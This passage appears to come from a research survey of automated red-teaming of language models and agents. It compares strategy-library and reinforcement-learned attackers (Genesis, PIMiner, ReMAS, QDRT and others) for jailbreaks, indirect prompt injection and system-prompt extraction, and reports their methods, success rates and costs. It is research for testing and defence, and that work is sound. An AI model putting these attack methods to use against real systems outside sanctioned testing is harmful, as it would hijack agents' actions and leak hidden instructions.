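*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that turns papers into working attacks, and it provides better evidence of how well this works. One model plans the implementation, another writes the code, and a third checks it line by line. The system reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points; some were higher and others lower.

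A paper's text alone was often not enough for the system to implement an attack well. On five attacks, the average ASR was 66.5% with only the text and 86.3% with the original code as well. The code raised ASR by nearly 49 points for one complicated attack, but by only about five for two simple ones. Because AutoRedTeamer's search retrieves abstracts, it may implement complicated attacks badly and then reject them for falling below the 30% threshold, which would bias the library towards attacks that are easy to describe.

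Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on newer models. Against GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, the average ASR was 29.5%, and individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. TAP, which had reached 86% on GPT-4o in their reproduction, failed completely. The two most successful attacks came from a paper published in October 2025, so a library with no additions since AutoRedTeamer appeared that March would not have included either.

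But new attacks do not work on every model. The one that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 scored 0% on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, where an attack from February 2025 reached 82%. Importing attacks is valuable mainly because it broadens the range available, and the system still has to learn which ones work on each target.

Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or code repository could contain hidden instructions for the agent that reads it. A system that writes and runs code based on such sources therefore needs to treat them as untrusted.

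### Newer targets

There appears to be no published test of AutoRedTeamer on models from 2025 or 2026. Mao and colleagues ran the closest comparison, which didn't include AutoRedTeamer. They tested stored attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running three models from 2026, with one attempt per task. AutoDAN-Turbo's libraries succeeded about 30% of the time on average. The best method, at 47%, stored an explanation of why each attack worked and the condition it needed. Mao and colleagues argue that without such an explanation, a tester can't tell whether an attack failed because the weakness is gone or because the attack didn't fit the task. AutoRedTeamer's success rates are ambiguous for the same reason.

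Several of AutoRedTeamer's developers also worked on a newer red-teaming agent with more than 200 attack strategies, described in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It optimised attacks against a stand-in agent, and people reviewed the attacks before the final tests. The attacks succeeded most often against an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 59.6%, and about 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most robust agent. Large attack libraries therefore still find failures in 2026 agents, but these results can't be credited to importing attacks automatically, because human specialists spent over 16,000 hours on the platform and its benchmark.

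## Genesis and PIMiner: strategy libraries for testing agents

An AI agent reads material that its user did not write, such as web pages, emails and the output of software tools. Someone can plant instructions in that material for the agent to follow, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. In a test, the attacker places text in a page or message that the agent reads while working for the user, and the attack succeeds only if the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. As Hofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, that means calling a specific function with the correct arguments. If the agent agrees to send a payment but enters the wrong account number, the attack has failed. A program can often check whether the agent took the action, so these results depend less on a judge's opinion than the chatbot results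 do.

*Genesis* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a strategy library to attack agents that browse the web. PIMiner, presented in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses one to attack agents that use tools, write code or operate a browser. PIMiner's developers call building the library "training", but it only changes text files. Both attackers keep their weights fixed, whereas other researchers have put a strategy pool inside reinforcement learning.

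### Two update rules

Genesis updates its library after each logged interaction.

1. Retrieve the ten stored strategies whose original tasks most resemble the new task.
2. Recombine them. A language model randomly modifies strategies that scored below 5 out of 10 and combines the strengths of those that scored above 5.
3. Write the test input, using the old and new strategies as examples. The attacker can also write a short program that modifies the input.
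4. Score the result. An exact match with the intended action gets 10, and a language model gives anything else between 1 and 9.
5. Summarise the interaction as a new strategy, in words or as code, and store it with its score and task.

Genesis searches its library by task, so it can use the library on the first attempt, while AutoDAN-Turbo first needs a response from the target.

PIMiner updates its library after each pairing of a dataset with a target, for example 20 office and banking cases with GPT-5.

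1. Route each case to three strategies, based on where each strategy has worked before. The router can also choose to start from scratch.
2. Make up to ten attempts at the case. The attacker sees the three strategies, its earlier attempts at this case and a summary of finished cases from the same pairing.
3. Sort the successes once every case has ended. A success that uses a known method becomes another example in that strategy's file. If it extends the method to a new setting, the file's stated scope widens. Only a new method gets a new file.
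4. Look for patterns in the failures, and correct the files that predicted success.

Suppose one method works on three shopping tasks and fails on five banking tasks. Genesis could end up with eight entries, three with high scores and five with low ones, because Zhang and colleagues describe no step that merges duplicates. PIMiner would keep one file with three examples and a warning about banking. PIMiner's library took up to 1,600 attempts to build, over eight pairings with 20 cases each, and contained only ten files describing seven strategies, few enough for a developer to read in full. But two of the seven strategies supplied about 80% of the recorded successes.

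### Learning from failed attempts

Both systems keep information from failures, which AutoDAN-Turbo discards. In Genesis, a failed attempt becomes a low-scoring strategy that the attacker may later retrieve and modify. The attacker can tell from the score that the strategy should change but not how, and it modifies the strategy at random. Zhang and colleagues report that success fell when they removed the modification step, which suggests that weak strategies are worth keeping to modify later.

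PIMiner tries to record when a strategy fails. If a strategy keeps failing on coding tasks where its file predicts success, the update narrows the file's scope and adds a failure condition. The library therefore changes even when every attempt in a run fails. This matters most for robust targets, where a library updated only from successes would gain almost no information.

An attack may fail because the target resisted it or because the target cannot perform the action at all. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) checked for the second possibility on another target by giving it the attacker's goal directly as the user's request, up to 50 times. PIMiner's update procedure has no such check, so it could count a failure against a strategy even when no strategy could have succeeded.

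Wang and colleagues did not test PIMiner without its failure records, so the value of those records is unknown. The closest evidence is that ASTRA did worse without its record of failed methods.

### Genesis on web tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested Genesis on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites. They chose 840 tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, where a wrong action could have serious consequences. They used 240 of these to build the library. The paper reports 600 test tasks in one place and 200 in another. The attacker had ten attempts per task to make the agent perform the right operation with a wrong value, such as buying a different company's shares.

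Zhang and colleagues tested Genesis on two web agents, SeeAct and WebExperT. The baselines included fixed injection methods, methods that optimise strings of characters, and AdvAgent, which fine-tunes an attacker on the target's responses. They report that Genesis outperformed all the baselines, but they give no cost figures, so the comparison does not show whether Genesis would beat a trained attacker with the same budget.

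In Genesis, removing the strategy library and the module that writes it reduced attack success more than any other change. In a separate test, retrieving a few strategies worked much better than retrieving none, but the benefit levelled off as more were retrieved, and very long lists slightly reduced success. These comparisons keep the attacker model and the number of attempts the same, so they are good evidence that the library itself helps. Strategies written only in words did nearly as well as those that combined words and code, while code alone did poorly.

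Zhang and colleagues also built libraries with three different models and swapped them. The results below are average success rates against SeeAct. In each column, a different model runs both the attacker and the target.

| Library built with | Used with GPT-4o | Used with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Used with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 41.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 44.9% | 20.8% |
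| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 38.2% | 24.0% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the system has to find more powerful strategies against robust models. Their evidence is that GPT-4o did slightly better with the other models' libraries than with its own. The table only weakly supports this. GPT-4o's largest gain is 2.3 points, and changing the software that measures similarity between tasks moved its result by up to 2.2 points. With Gemini, the GPT-5 library did worst of the three.

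A more cautious reading is that libraries carry over fairly well, since a borrowed library never lowered results by more than seven points. But Genesis normally keeps adding to its library during the test, and if it did so here, the new entries could have made up for a poor borrowed library. The design also cannot separate the attacker's strength from the target's robustness, so GPT-5's low results could reflect either or both.

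### PIMiner on unseen targets

PIMiner's library stays frozen during testing, which makes transfer easier to judge. Wang and colleagues built it by having Claude Opus 4.7 attack GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and IPI Arena, which covers tool use, coding and browsing. They then tested the library against nine targets on 21 other IPI Arena cases and 30 other AgentDojo cases, again with Opus 4.7 as the attacker and ten attempts per case.

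| Target | In library building? | IPI Arena | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 81.0% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The library can be used against models that played no part in building it, except Claude Opus 4.5, against which it succeeded once on each benchmark. Hofer and colleagues cite a large public competition that showed significant barriers to transfer between open and frontier models, so success on one group of models is a poor guide to success on another.

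These rates are for the whole system. To measure memory's contribution, Wang and colleagues switched to two cheaper attackers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averaged success on IPI Arena over four unseen targets. When the attacker remembered only its own attempts at the current case, average success was 19.8 points lower than the full system's with Haiku and 17.8 points lower with Sonnet.

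That gain of 18 to 20 points comes partly from the frozen library and partly from a summary that the attacker builds during the test from earlier cases against the same target. Each helped without the other. A developer with only one case to test would get no benefit from the summary.

Routing saved money by shortening the attacker's input by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet, without much effect on success. The success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points with Haiku, about one case in 84, and rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet.

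Wang and colleagues also compared PIMiner with PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning separately for each target. On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better than PISmith against GPT-5-nano (53% to 38%) but worse against GPT-4o-mini (73% to 78%) and GPT-4.1-nano (63% to 81%). Of the three, only GPT-5-nano was a target while PIMiner was building its library. This suggests that a library is somewhat less effective on unseen targets, though the gaps for GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-nano, the two largest, are each only about five cases out of 30.

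On InjecAgent, a third benchmark not used to build the library, PIMiner succeeded on every case against all three models. PISmith did too, so the benchmark is too easy to separate them. PAIR succeeded on 24%, 32% and 1% of cases. Wang and colleagues took the baseline figures from the PISmith paper instead of rerunning the methods with Opus 4.7, so the gap between PIMiner and PAIR reflects the library, the attacker model and possibly the choice of cases.

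### A strong model's library in a cheaper attacker

A strong model could write the library once, and cheaper models could then use it for routine testing. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the library to PAIR, with six attacker models from outside the Claude family. Each attacker had ten attempts per case against GPT-4o-mini. They report improvements across the six attackers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, success rose from 3 of 21 cases (14%) to 11 (52%).

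This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a library can help a cheaper attacker, because the attacker, target and number of attempts stayed the same. The full PIMiner system with Opus 4.7 reached 81% on the same target, so the library closed just over half the gap between the cheap attacker and the full system. The rest of the gap reflects Opus 4.7 itself and the memory of earlier cases. GPT-4o-mini was the easiest target on this benchmark, and the experiment does not show whether a cheap attacker could use the same strategies against a robust target.

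The costs explain why reuse is attractive. Wang and colleagues estimate the following for building the library:

| Component | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker (Opus 4.7) | $115 |
| Queries to the targets | $20 |
| Router (Opus 4.7) | $7 |
| Updating the library (Opus 4.7) | $5 |

The paper emphasises the $20, which assumes that a Claude Code subscription covers the rest, and contrasts it with more than $100 in target queries for reinforcement learning against a model such as GPT-5. Without the subscription, PIMiner's total is about $147. Almost all of that goes on exploration, and turning the results into strategies costs about 3%. The fairer argument for PIMiner is that one library can be used against many targets, while PISmith needs a new attacker for each.

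### Better attempts or more of them

Wang and colleagues report that allowing ten attempts instead of one raised PIMiner's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IPI Arena from 28.6% to 42.9%. Two thirds of the successful cases needed only one attempt, although the library already included what PIMiner had learned from attacking the same model on other cases.

In a larger independent test, Damianakis and Psounis ran PIMiner on 949 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller model than Opus 4.7, as both attacker and target. Qwen also built the library, using other attempts against itself. They gave PIMiner the same computing budget, including preparation, as a full run of their own system, AutoPI, which needs no preparation. One version of AutoPI tries every technique in a published list, and another repeatedly rewrites the benchmark's standard injection.

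| Attacker | Attempts allowed per case | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill, trained by reinforcement learning | 41 | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard injection | 601 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 529 | 42.9% |

PIMiner succeeded on 31.9% of cases at its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the standard injection, which is a fixed template. But it used about 14 GPU-seconds per attempt, 24 times as much as AutoPI, mainly because its attacker writes so much text. AutoPI's repeated rewriting eventually overtook it. Even with 100 attempts, well over its budget, PIMiner succeeded on only 65.4% of cases.

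The trained attacker had the highest success rate, but PIMiner's successes were more varied. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each system, PIMiner's covered an average of 20.4 of the 34 techniques in their taxonomy, and Climbing the Hill's covered 16.5. AutoPI's full sweep covered 22.9, but the comparison favours AutoPI because it directly searches the taxonomy, which Damianakis and Psounis created themselves. That bias does not affect the comparison between PIMiner and the trained attacker in the same way, though PIMiner tends to combine several techniques in one injection, which raises its count.

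A rival team ran this test and replaced the strong model that PIMiner's developers recommend for writing the library. The test also didn't include PIMiner without its library, so it cannot show how much of the 31.9% came from stored strategies. It does show that a library has to save enough attempts to offset the extra text the attacker reads and writes.

The methods performed almost equally against Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer and more robust target. PIMiner succeeded on 5 of 97 cases with at least 50 attempts each. Climbing the Hill also succeeded on 5, AutoPI's best versions on 6, and the standard injection on 4 with a single attempt.

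## Reinforcement-learned attackers with and without a stored memory

In the test by Damianakis and Psounis, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded more often than PIMiner, but its successes used fewer techniques. Trained attackers often succeed more but vary less, because the usual training objective rewards only success. Researchers have tried to increase variety by changing the reward or by training the target at the same time. Some have also given a trained attacker a store of past strategies, which raises its success rate but can make its attacks even less varied.

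### Why the objective favours repetition

The attacker is usually trained to maximize the judge's expected score $r$ minus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for diverging from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The score depends only on the current prompt $x$ and the target's response $y$, so the hundredth copy of a successful prompt gets the same expected score as the first. Without the penalty, an attacker that always writes the single best prompt is optimal.

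With the penalty, the optimal attacker writes each prompt with probability

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{\bar r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the prompt's average score and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes role-play prompts and misspelled prompts equally often, and they score 0.9 and 0.8. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimal attacker uses role play 73% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it uses role play more than 99.99% of the time, although misspelling works almost as well.

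A stronger penalty keeps the attacks more varied but makes them less successful. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several strengths in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* and found none that gave both variety and success. A strong penalty keeps the attacker close to the reference model, which may be bad at red-teaming.

If both kinds of prompt scored 0.9, the formula would leave them at 50% each. Training can still favour one of them, because the attacker learns only from the prompts it happens to write. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a common training method in which the attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request and receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The method then compares each reward with the average $\bar r$ of its group, scaled by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

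$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the successful prompts more likely and the others less likely. If all four successes used role play, the next batch will contain more role play and fewer misspelled prompts, so the attacker has fewer chances to learn that misspelling works too.

Tava's records fit this account. Attacks that resembled the previous round's successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled its failures. The successful attacks were also less varied than the full set, so the training signal favored a narrower range of attacks from the start. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to the success-only reward but does not claim proof, since the experiments never changed the reward.

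### Rewards for writing something new

Hong and colleagues changed the reward directly. Their attacker maximises the expected value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi_\theta(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The first two terms are the judge's score and the drift penalty. The third term rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The two $B_i$ terms are novelty rewards, which compare the prompt with every prompt the attacker has written during training. One measures word overlap and the other measures similarity of meaning. The reward for a prompt falls each time the attacker repeats it. The list of old prompts is a stored memory, but it is used only to calculate the reward and is not part of the attacker's input.

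In a task where the attacker extended film reviews, the novelty rewards increased variety without reducing success. On instruction-following models, they increased both variety and success. Adding randomness alone, through the third term or a higher sampling temperature, helped much less.

The attacker, a GPT-2 model with only 137 million parameters, also found 196 prompts that led Llama 2-chat 7B to give responses classified as toxic. The four prompts printed in the paper's main text are all innocent questions, and the responses are odd rather than dangerous. In one, the target denies that college football is a real activity. The classifier gave the four responses a 51% to 94% chance of being toxic. At least some of the 196 prompts may therefore expose errors in the classifier rather than failures in the target.

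GFlowNets, a family of generative models, replace maximisation with sampling in proportion to reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied them to red-teaming in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*. If $R(x)$ is the reward for a prompt, the attacker should write that prompt with probability $R(x)/Z$. A common way to train such a model is to minimise

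$$\left(\log Z + \log \pi_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

With rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the two kinds of prompt in the example would get shares of 53% and 47%. If the attacker wrote role play 80% of the time, this loss would reduce that share even though role play succeeds. But if $R(x)$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\bar r(x)/\lambda}$, a GFlowNet has the same target distribution as the usual objective, and a small $\lambda$ concentrates it just as strongly.

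The loss also can't teach the attacker a successful kind of prompt that never appears in training. *DiveR-CT* (2024) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma for methods that match probabilities to rewards, because the attacker has no incentive to search for new kinds of prompt. It also finds that novelty rewards based on past prompts lose their effect as training continues.

A third remedy is to give the attacker many different goals. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI have a language model write the goals, each with its own rule for judging success. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal. It sees its earlier attempts and gets a higher reward for a prompt that differs from them. One version removes the part of each prompt's embedding that reflects the goal before comparing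 prompts, so that the attacker is rewarded for new tactics instead of new topics.

The attacker's rewards are multiplied, not added. A near-copy with a success score of 0.9 and a novelty score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09, while a new attack that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. Adding the scores would give 1.0 for the copy and 1.2 for the new attack, a much smaller penalty for copying.

Beutel and colleagues tested this against GPT-4 Turbo, with three training runs per method. Higher diversity values mean the attacks' embeddings are less similar.

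| Attacker | ASR | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the judge's score | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

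The problem is worst when the attacker is trained on the judge's score alone, which gives nearly perfect success but almost no variety. Using generated goals restores much of the variety and lowers success only modestly. The 69% success rate for novelty rewards is unreliable because success varied enormously between the three runs.

However, the attackers mostly ignored the goals. The ASR counts any response that OpenAI's moderation system classifies as unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether the response met the specific goal, success was 15% with one attempt and 3% with several. The attackers had learned to elicit whatever unsafe responses were easiest to get, so the tests cover less than the variety of goals suggests.

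These experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used targets that developers have since replaced, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Diversity rewards were still difficult to use in 2026, when *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* added one to an attacker based on Qwen3-8B. In some runs, the attacker became more varied and succeeded more often on new kinds of goal, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. The best attackers trained without this reward had slightly less varied successes than the untrained model.

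### Training the target at the same time

An attacker trained against a fixed target can keep earning rewards from one working prompt. If the target learns to resist that prompt, the reward disappears and the attacker has to find another prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* applies this idea in Self-RedTeam, a system where one model plays both attacker and defender.

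1. The model receives a harmful or harmless request and, as the attacker, rewrites it to look like a different kind of request. A harmful request should stay harmful, and a harmless one should stay harmless.
2. The same model, as the defender, responds without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labels the harmfulness of the prompt and the response, and whether the response is a refusal.
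4. The attacker earns a reward if the defender responds harmfully or refuses a harmless prompt. The defender earns one for safe responses and appropriate refusals.
5. Training updates the shared weights with the rewards from both roles.

The baseline trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. Near the end of training, the researchers sampled about 250 attacks from each system, using the same starting requests. GPT-4o then compared each attack with its starting request and assigned the attack to one of the 35 published tactics.

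| | Attacker trained alone | Attacker and defender trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy $H$, in bits | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics, $2^H$ | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker trained alone used one tactic in 214 of 248 attacks, surrounding the request with detailed context. Training both roles more than doubled the effective number of tactics, but five of the 35 tactics still accounted for 99% of the attacks. The classification included failed attacks, so it measures which tactics the attacker tried, not how many worked.

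This comparison can't isolate the effect of a changing defender, because the attacker's weights in Self-RedTeam also learn to defend, while the baseline's learn only to attack. Sharing weights clearly matters for some models. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write the attack in 25% of sampled cases, while Qwen models refused in about 0.1% or fewer. A changing defender was evidently not enough by itself to keep attacks varied, since a version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning before each move also had one, yet produced the least varied attacks of all.

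Tava's experiment is cleaner because the attacker and defender are separate models. One attacker trained against a frozen defender, and another against a defender updated after every second attacker update. Tava used embedding distances between attacks on the same request to measure how much of the untrained attacker's variety each attacker kept. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker with the frozen defender kept 50% and the other kept 89%.

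That gap supports the idea that a changing defender slows the loss of variety, but each figure comes from a single run. Tava had already run the changing-defender setup three times in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). Variety first dropped below 75% between the 10th and 12th updates, so the 89% may be partly luck.

The narrowing eventually happened anyway in those earlier runs, too. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original variety. Two of them first became more varied, reaching 141% and 166% of their original variety within the first two updates, so a short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. Over the full runs, the success rate of the attackers' first attempts against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

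One reason may be that a defender update does not block every attack similar to a successful one. Tava found that attacks resembling earlier successes kept their advantage after the defender had changed. An attacker can therefore keep earning rewards with attacks similar to its old ones.

### A strategy pool inside the training loop

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReMAS, which combines a trained attacker with a strategy pool modelled on AutoDAN-Turbo's library. ReMAS attacks groups of AI agents in which a coordinator passes each request to a specialised agent, such as one for coding or translation. The attack succeeds if the specialised agent reveals its hidden instructions. ReMAS trains one model to rewrite a known attack prompt using the strategy pool, and a second model, without the pool, to wrap the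 rewritten prompt so that it reaches the intended agent largely unchanged.

1. Start with an empty pool, and leave retrieval off for the first five training steps while the pool fills.
2. At every step, compare each rewritten prompt with the original. If it recovers more of the hidden instructions, store it with a name, a one-sentence description and its gain in reward.
3. Keep the 1,000 entries with the largest gains and discard the rest. Draw up to 200 of those at random to form a second, random pool.
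4. For each original prompt, look up stored entries that started from similar prompts. Show the attacker the best one if its gain is at least 0.5. Otherwise show up to three with gains from 0.2 to 0.5, or, failing that, up to three weaker ones as examples to avoid.
5. With probability 0.3, replace one of the retrieved entries with a draw from the random pool.
6. Update the attacker's weights with the rewards for its new prompts.

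Steps 3 and 4 both favour the entries with the largest gains. The attacker imitates those entries, and if the imitations succeed, training makes the attacker more likely to produce them even without the pool. Editing the pool may therefore not be enough to undo this effect of training.

The random draw in step 5 interrupts this cycle about three times in ten, but it can only return entries that survived the pruning in step 3. If one kind of strategy produces modest gains, the pruning may delete every example of it.

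Jia and colleagues tested the pool by training the rewriting model without it, with it, and with both the pool and the random draw. Adding the pool raised success greatly for almost all of the seven types of agent but tended to make the prompts less varied. Adding the random draw generally raised success again and increased variety slightly. The chart of these results has no printed values, so the size of each effect is hard to judge.

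Stored memory can therefore narrow the range of attacks an attacker produces, just as training can. The experiment does not show how much the attacker still depends on the pool after training, because ReMAS keeps using the pool during testing. It freezes the pool and always retrieves the highest-scoring strategies, with no random draw. Testing without the pool would show how much the attacker had learned in its weights.

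There is also no version with the same pool and a fixed attacker. The nearest comparison is with AutoDAN-Turbo, whose library Jia and colleagues built on the same training data. These are averages over the seven types of agent:

| | Reached the intended agent | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ReMAS | 99% | 81% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 62% | 21% |
| PAIR | 24% | 6% |

Part of the gap comes from ReMAS's wrapping step, which the other methods lack. Assuming an attack must reach the intended agent to succeed, about 34% of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks that reached it succeeded, compared with about 81% for ReMAS. The remaining difference is large, but it reflects both the training and ReMAS's specialised design. During training, ReMAS also had access to the coordinator's choice of agent and the text it forwarded.

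The trained attacker kept much of its success against agents running on four other language models, with average success rates between 48% and 64%. AutoDAN-Turbo's rates against these agents were 4% to 18%. The narrowing in training evidently did not limit ReMAS to one target model, although all the targets were small open models and the task stayed the same.

A store can also discourage repetition. *PIPETTE* (2026), which presents a system for prompt injection, found that trained attackers could satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. Its attacker earns an extra reward for strategies missing from a dictionary. The system adds each successful attack to the data used to update that dictionary, so a strategy earns less reward once the attacker has mastered it. In ReMAS, by contrast, a successful strategy becomes more likely to appear in the attacker's instructions. Memory can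 therefore widen or narrow a trained attacker's range of strategies, depending on whether the system uses it to reward new strategies or to supply examples for imitation.

### Research and practice at AI developers

Researchers at large companies wrote several of these papers. Beutel and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and most of the ReMAS team works at ByteDance, where the 600 original attack prompts came from anonymised business traffic. This shows that companies are investigating trained attackers, but it is weak evidence that they rely on such attackers in routine testing.

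Tava, who works at Microsoft, briefly describes red-teaming practice, citing lessons on the importance of human judgement from red-teaming more than 100 products, and a toolkit called PyRIT that handles recurring tasks. Tava doesn't specify whether the attackers in that work have fixed or trained weights.

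## QDRT: archive search and trained attackers scored on one grid

The strategy pool in ReMAS tended to narrow its attacker's prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), by Wang and colleagues, instead uses an archive during training to keep the attacker's training data varied. The 2026 revision adds Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming as baselines and places every method's prompts on the same grid, so it compares archive search directly with reinforcement learning.

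The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. The categories come from Llama Guard's taxonomy. The styles are largely the same as Rainbow Teaming's, plus the straightforward request, which has no disguise.

### Four attackers and one archive

QDRT trains four small attackers that start from GPT-2. It divides the styles among them, and each attacker covers all 14 risk categories in its own styles, because a style usually carries over easily from one category to another. Training lasts 5,000 steps.

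1. Start every attacker from a model fine-tuned on harmful prompts.
2. Ask an attacker for a prompt in one of its cells, for example fraud and slang, and send the prompt to the target.
3. Have judge models score the response and decide which cell the prompt belongs to.
4. Store the prompt in that cell. If the cell is full, the newcomer replaces the lowest-scoring prompt there, provided it scores higher.
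5. Update the attacker's weights, partly with old prompts from the archive. QDRT picks one of the attacker's cells, then a stored prompt from it, favouring high scores.
6. Every 400 steps, check which styles each attacker writes most. The attackers then take turns, each receiving the unassigned style that it produces most often.

QDRT tells each attacker which risk category $c$ and style $s$ to aim for, and the reward depends on whether it hit them as well as on the judge's score $r(x,y)$. In outline,

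$$R_{c,s}(x,y) = G\big(\,r(x,y),\; p_\phi(c \mid x,y),\; p_\psi(s \mid x)\,\big)$$

where $G$ rises with each of its three inputs. Llama Guard 3 supplies both the toxicity score $r$ and the probability $p_\phi$ that the exchange falls in category $c$. Another language model estimates the probability $p_\psi$ that the prompt uses style $s$. Suppose the attacker should write about fraud in slang but writes a role-play prompt about violence. Even if the response is very harmful, the prompt earns less than an equally harmful one in the right cell. Repeating one successful prompt for every cell therefore stops paying.

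The archive serves as a replay buffer, a store of past attempts that an attacker can learn from again. The GFlowNets attacker of Lee, Kim and colleagues, which samples prompts in proportion to their reward, already had such a buffer. That buffer rejects near-copies and drops the lowest-scoring prompt when it is full. If role play about fraud often scores 0.95 and slang never scores above 0.6, it will gradually lose its slang prompts. In QDRT, slang prompts compete only within their own cells, so the attacker can keep learning from them. QDRT's buffer holds up to 5,000 prompts, or about 32 per cell if the cells are equal in size.

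Stored prompts affect QDRT's attackers only through changes to their weights, whereas ReMAS's attacker reads its pool directly. Developers can therefore run QDRT's finished attackers without the archive.

### What the buffer and the conditioning each add

Wang and colleagues took QDRT apart in tests on three small targets: GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Archive as buffer | Told which cell to aim for | Styles assigned |
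|---|---|---|---|
| Several attackers only | no | no | no |
| With the archive | yes | no | no |
| With random assignment | yes | yes | at random |
| Full QDRT | yes | yes | by what each attacker writes |

QDRT-Vanilla, which uses several attackers but no archive or conditioning, beat a single GFlowNets attacker in both coverage and QD-score. Adding the archive improved both measures, and adding conditioning improved them further. Adaptive assignment gave the best results. No version used conditioning without the archive, so the experiment shows only that the archive helps unconditioned attackers. A conditioned attacker, which already aims for every cell, might gain less from it.

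The effect of conditioning is easier to measure in the fine-tuning stage, before any reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the cell as part of the input, using both the standard method and GEM, a method designed to preserve variety. These are the shares of the 154 cells that each model's prompts filled:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
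| Standard fine-tuning | 58% | 57% | 61% |
| Standard, conditioned | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| GEM | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| GEM, conditioned | 75% | 83% | 82% |

Conditioning adds 9 to 17 percentage points. Full QDRT reaches 96% to 98% on these targets, so conditioned fine-tuning alone closes between a third and a half of the gap between GEM and QDRT. It is also much simpler, since it needs labelled examples but no reward, replay buffer or further training against the target.

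The number of attackers matters less. On Gemma, QDRT had a QD-score of 91.3 with two attackers, 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight, while coverage stayed at 96% to 98%. Reassigning styles every 200 or 800 steps instead of the default 400 lowered the QD-score to 87.3 and 89.1, respectively. The default may be a good compromise, or differences of this size may be due to chance.

### The five methods on one grid

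REINFORCE, the simplest of the trained baselines, maximises the judge's score with the usual drift penalty. Each entry below gives coverage, then the QD-score out of 154.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
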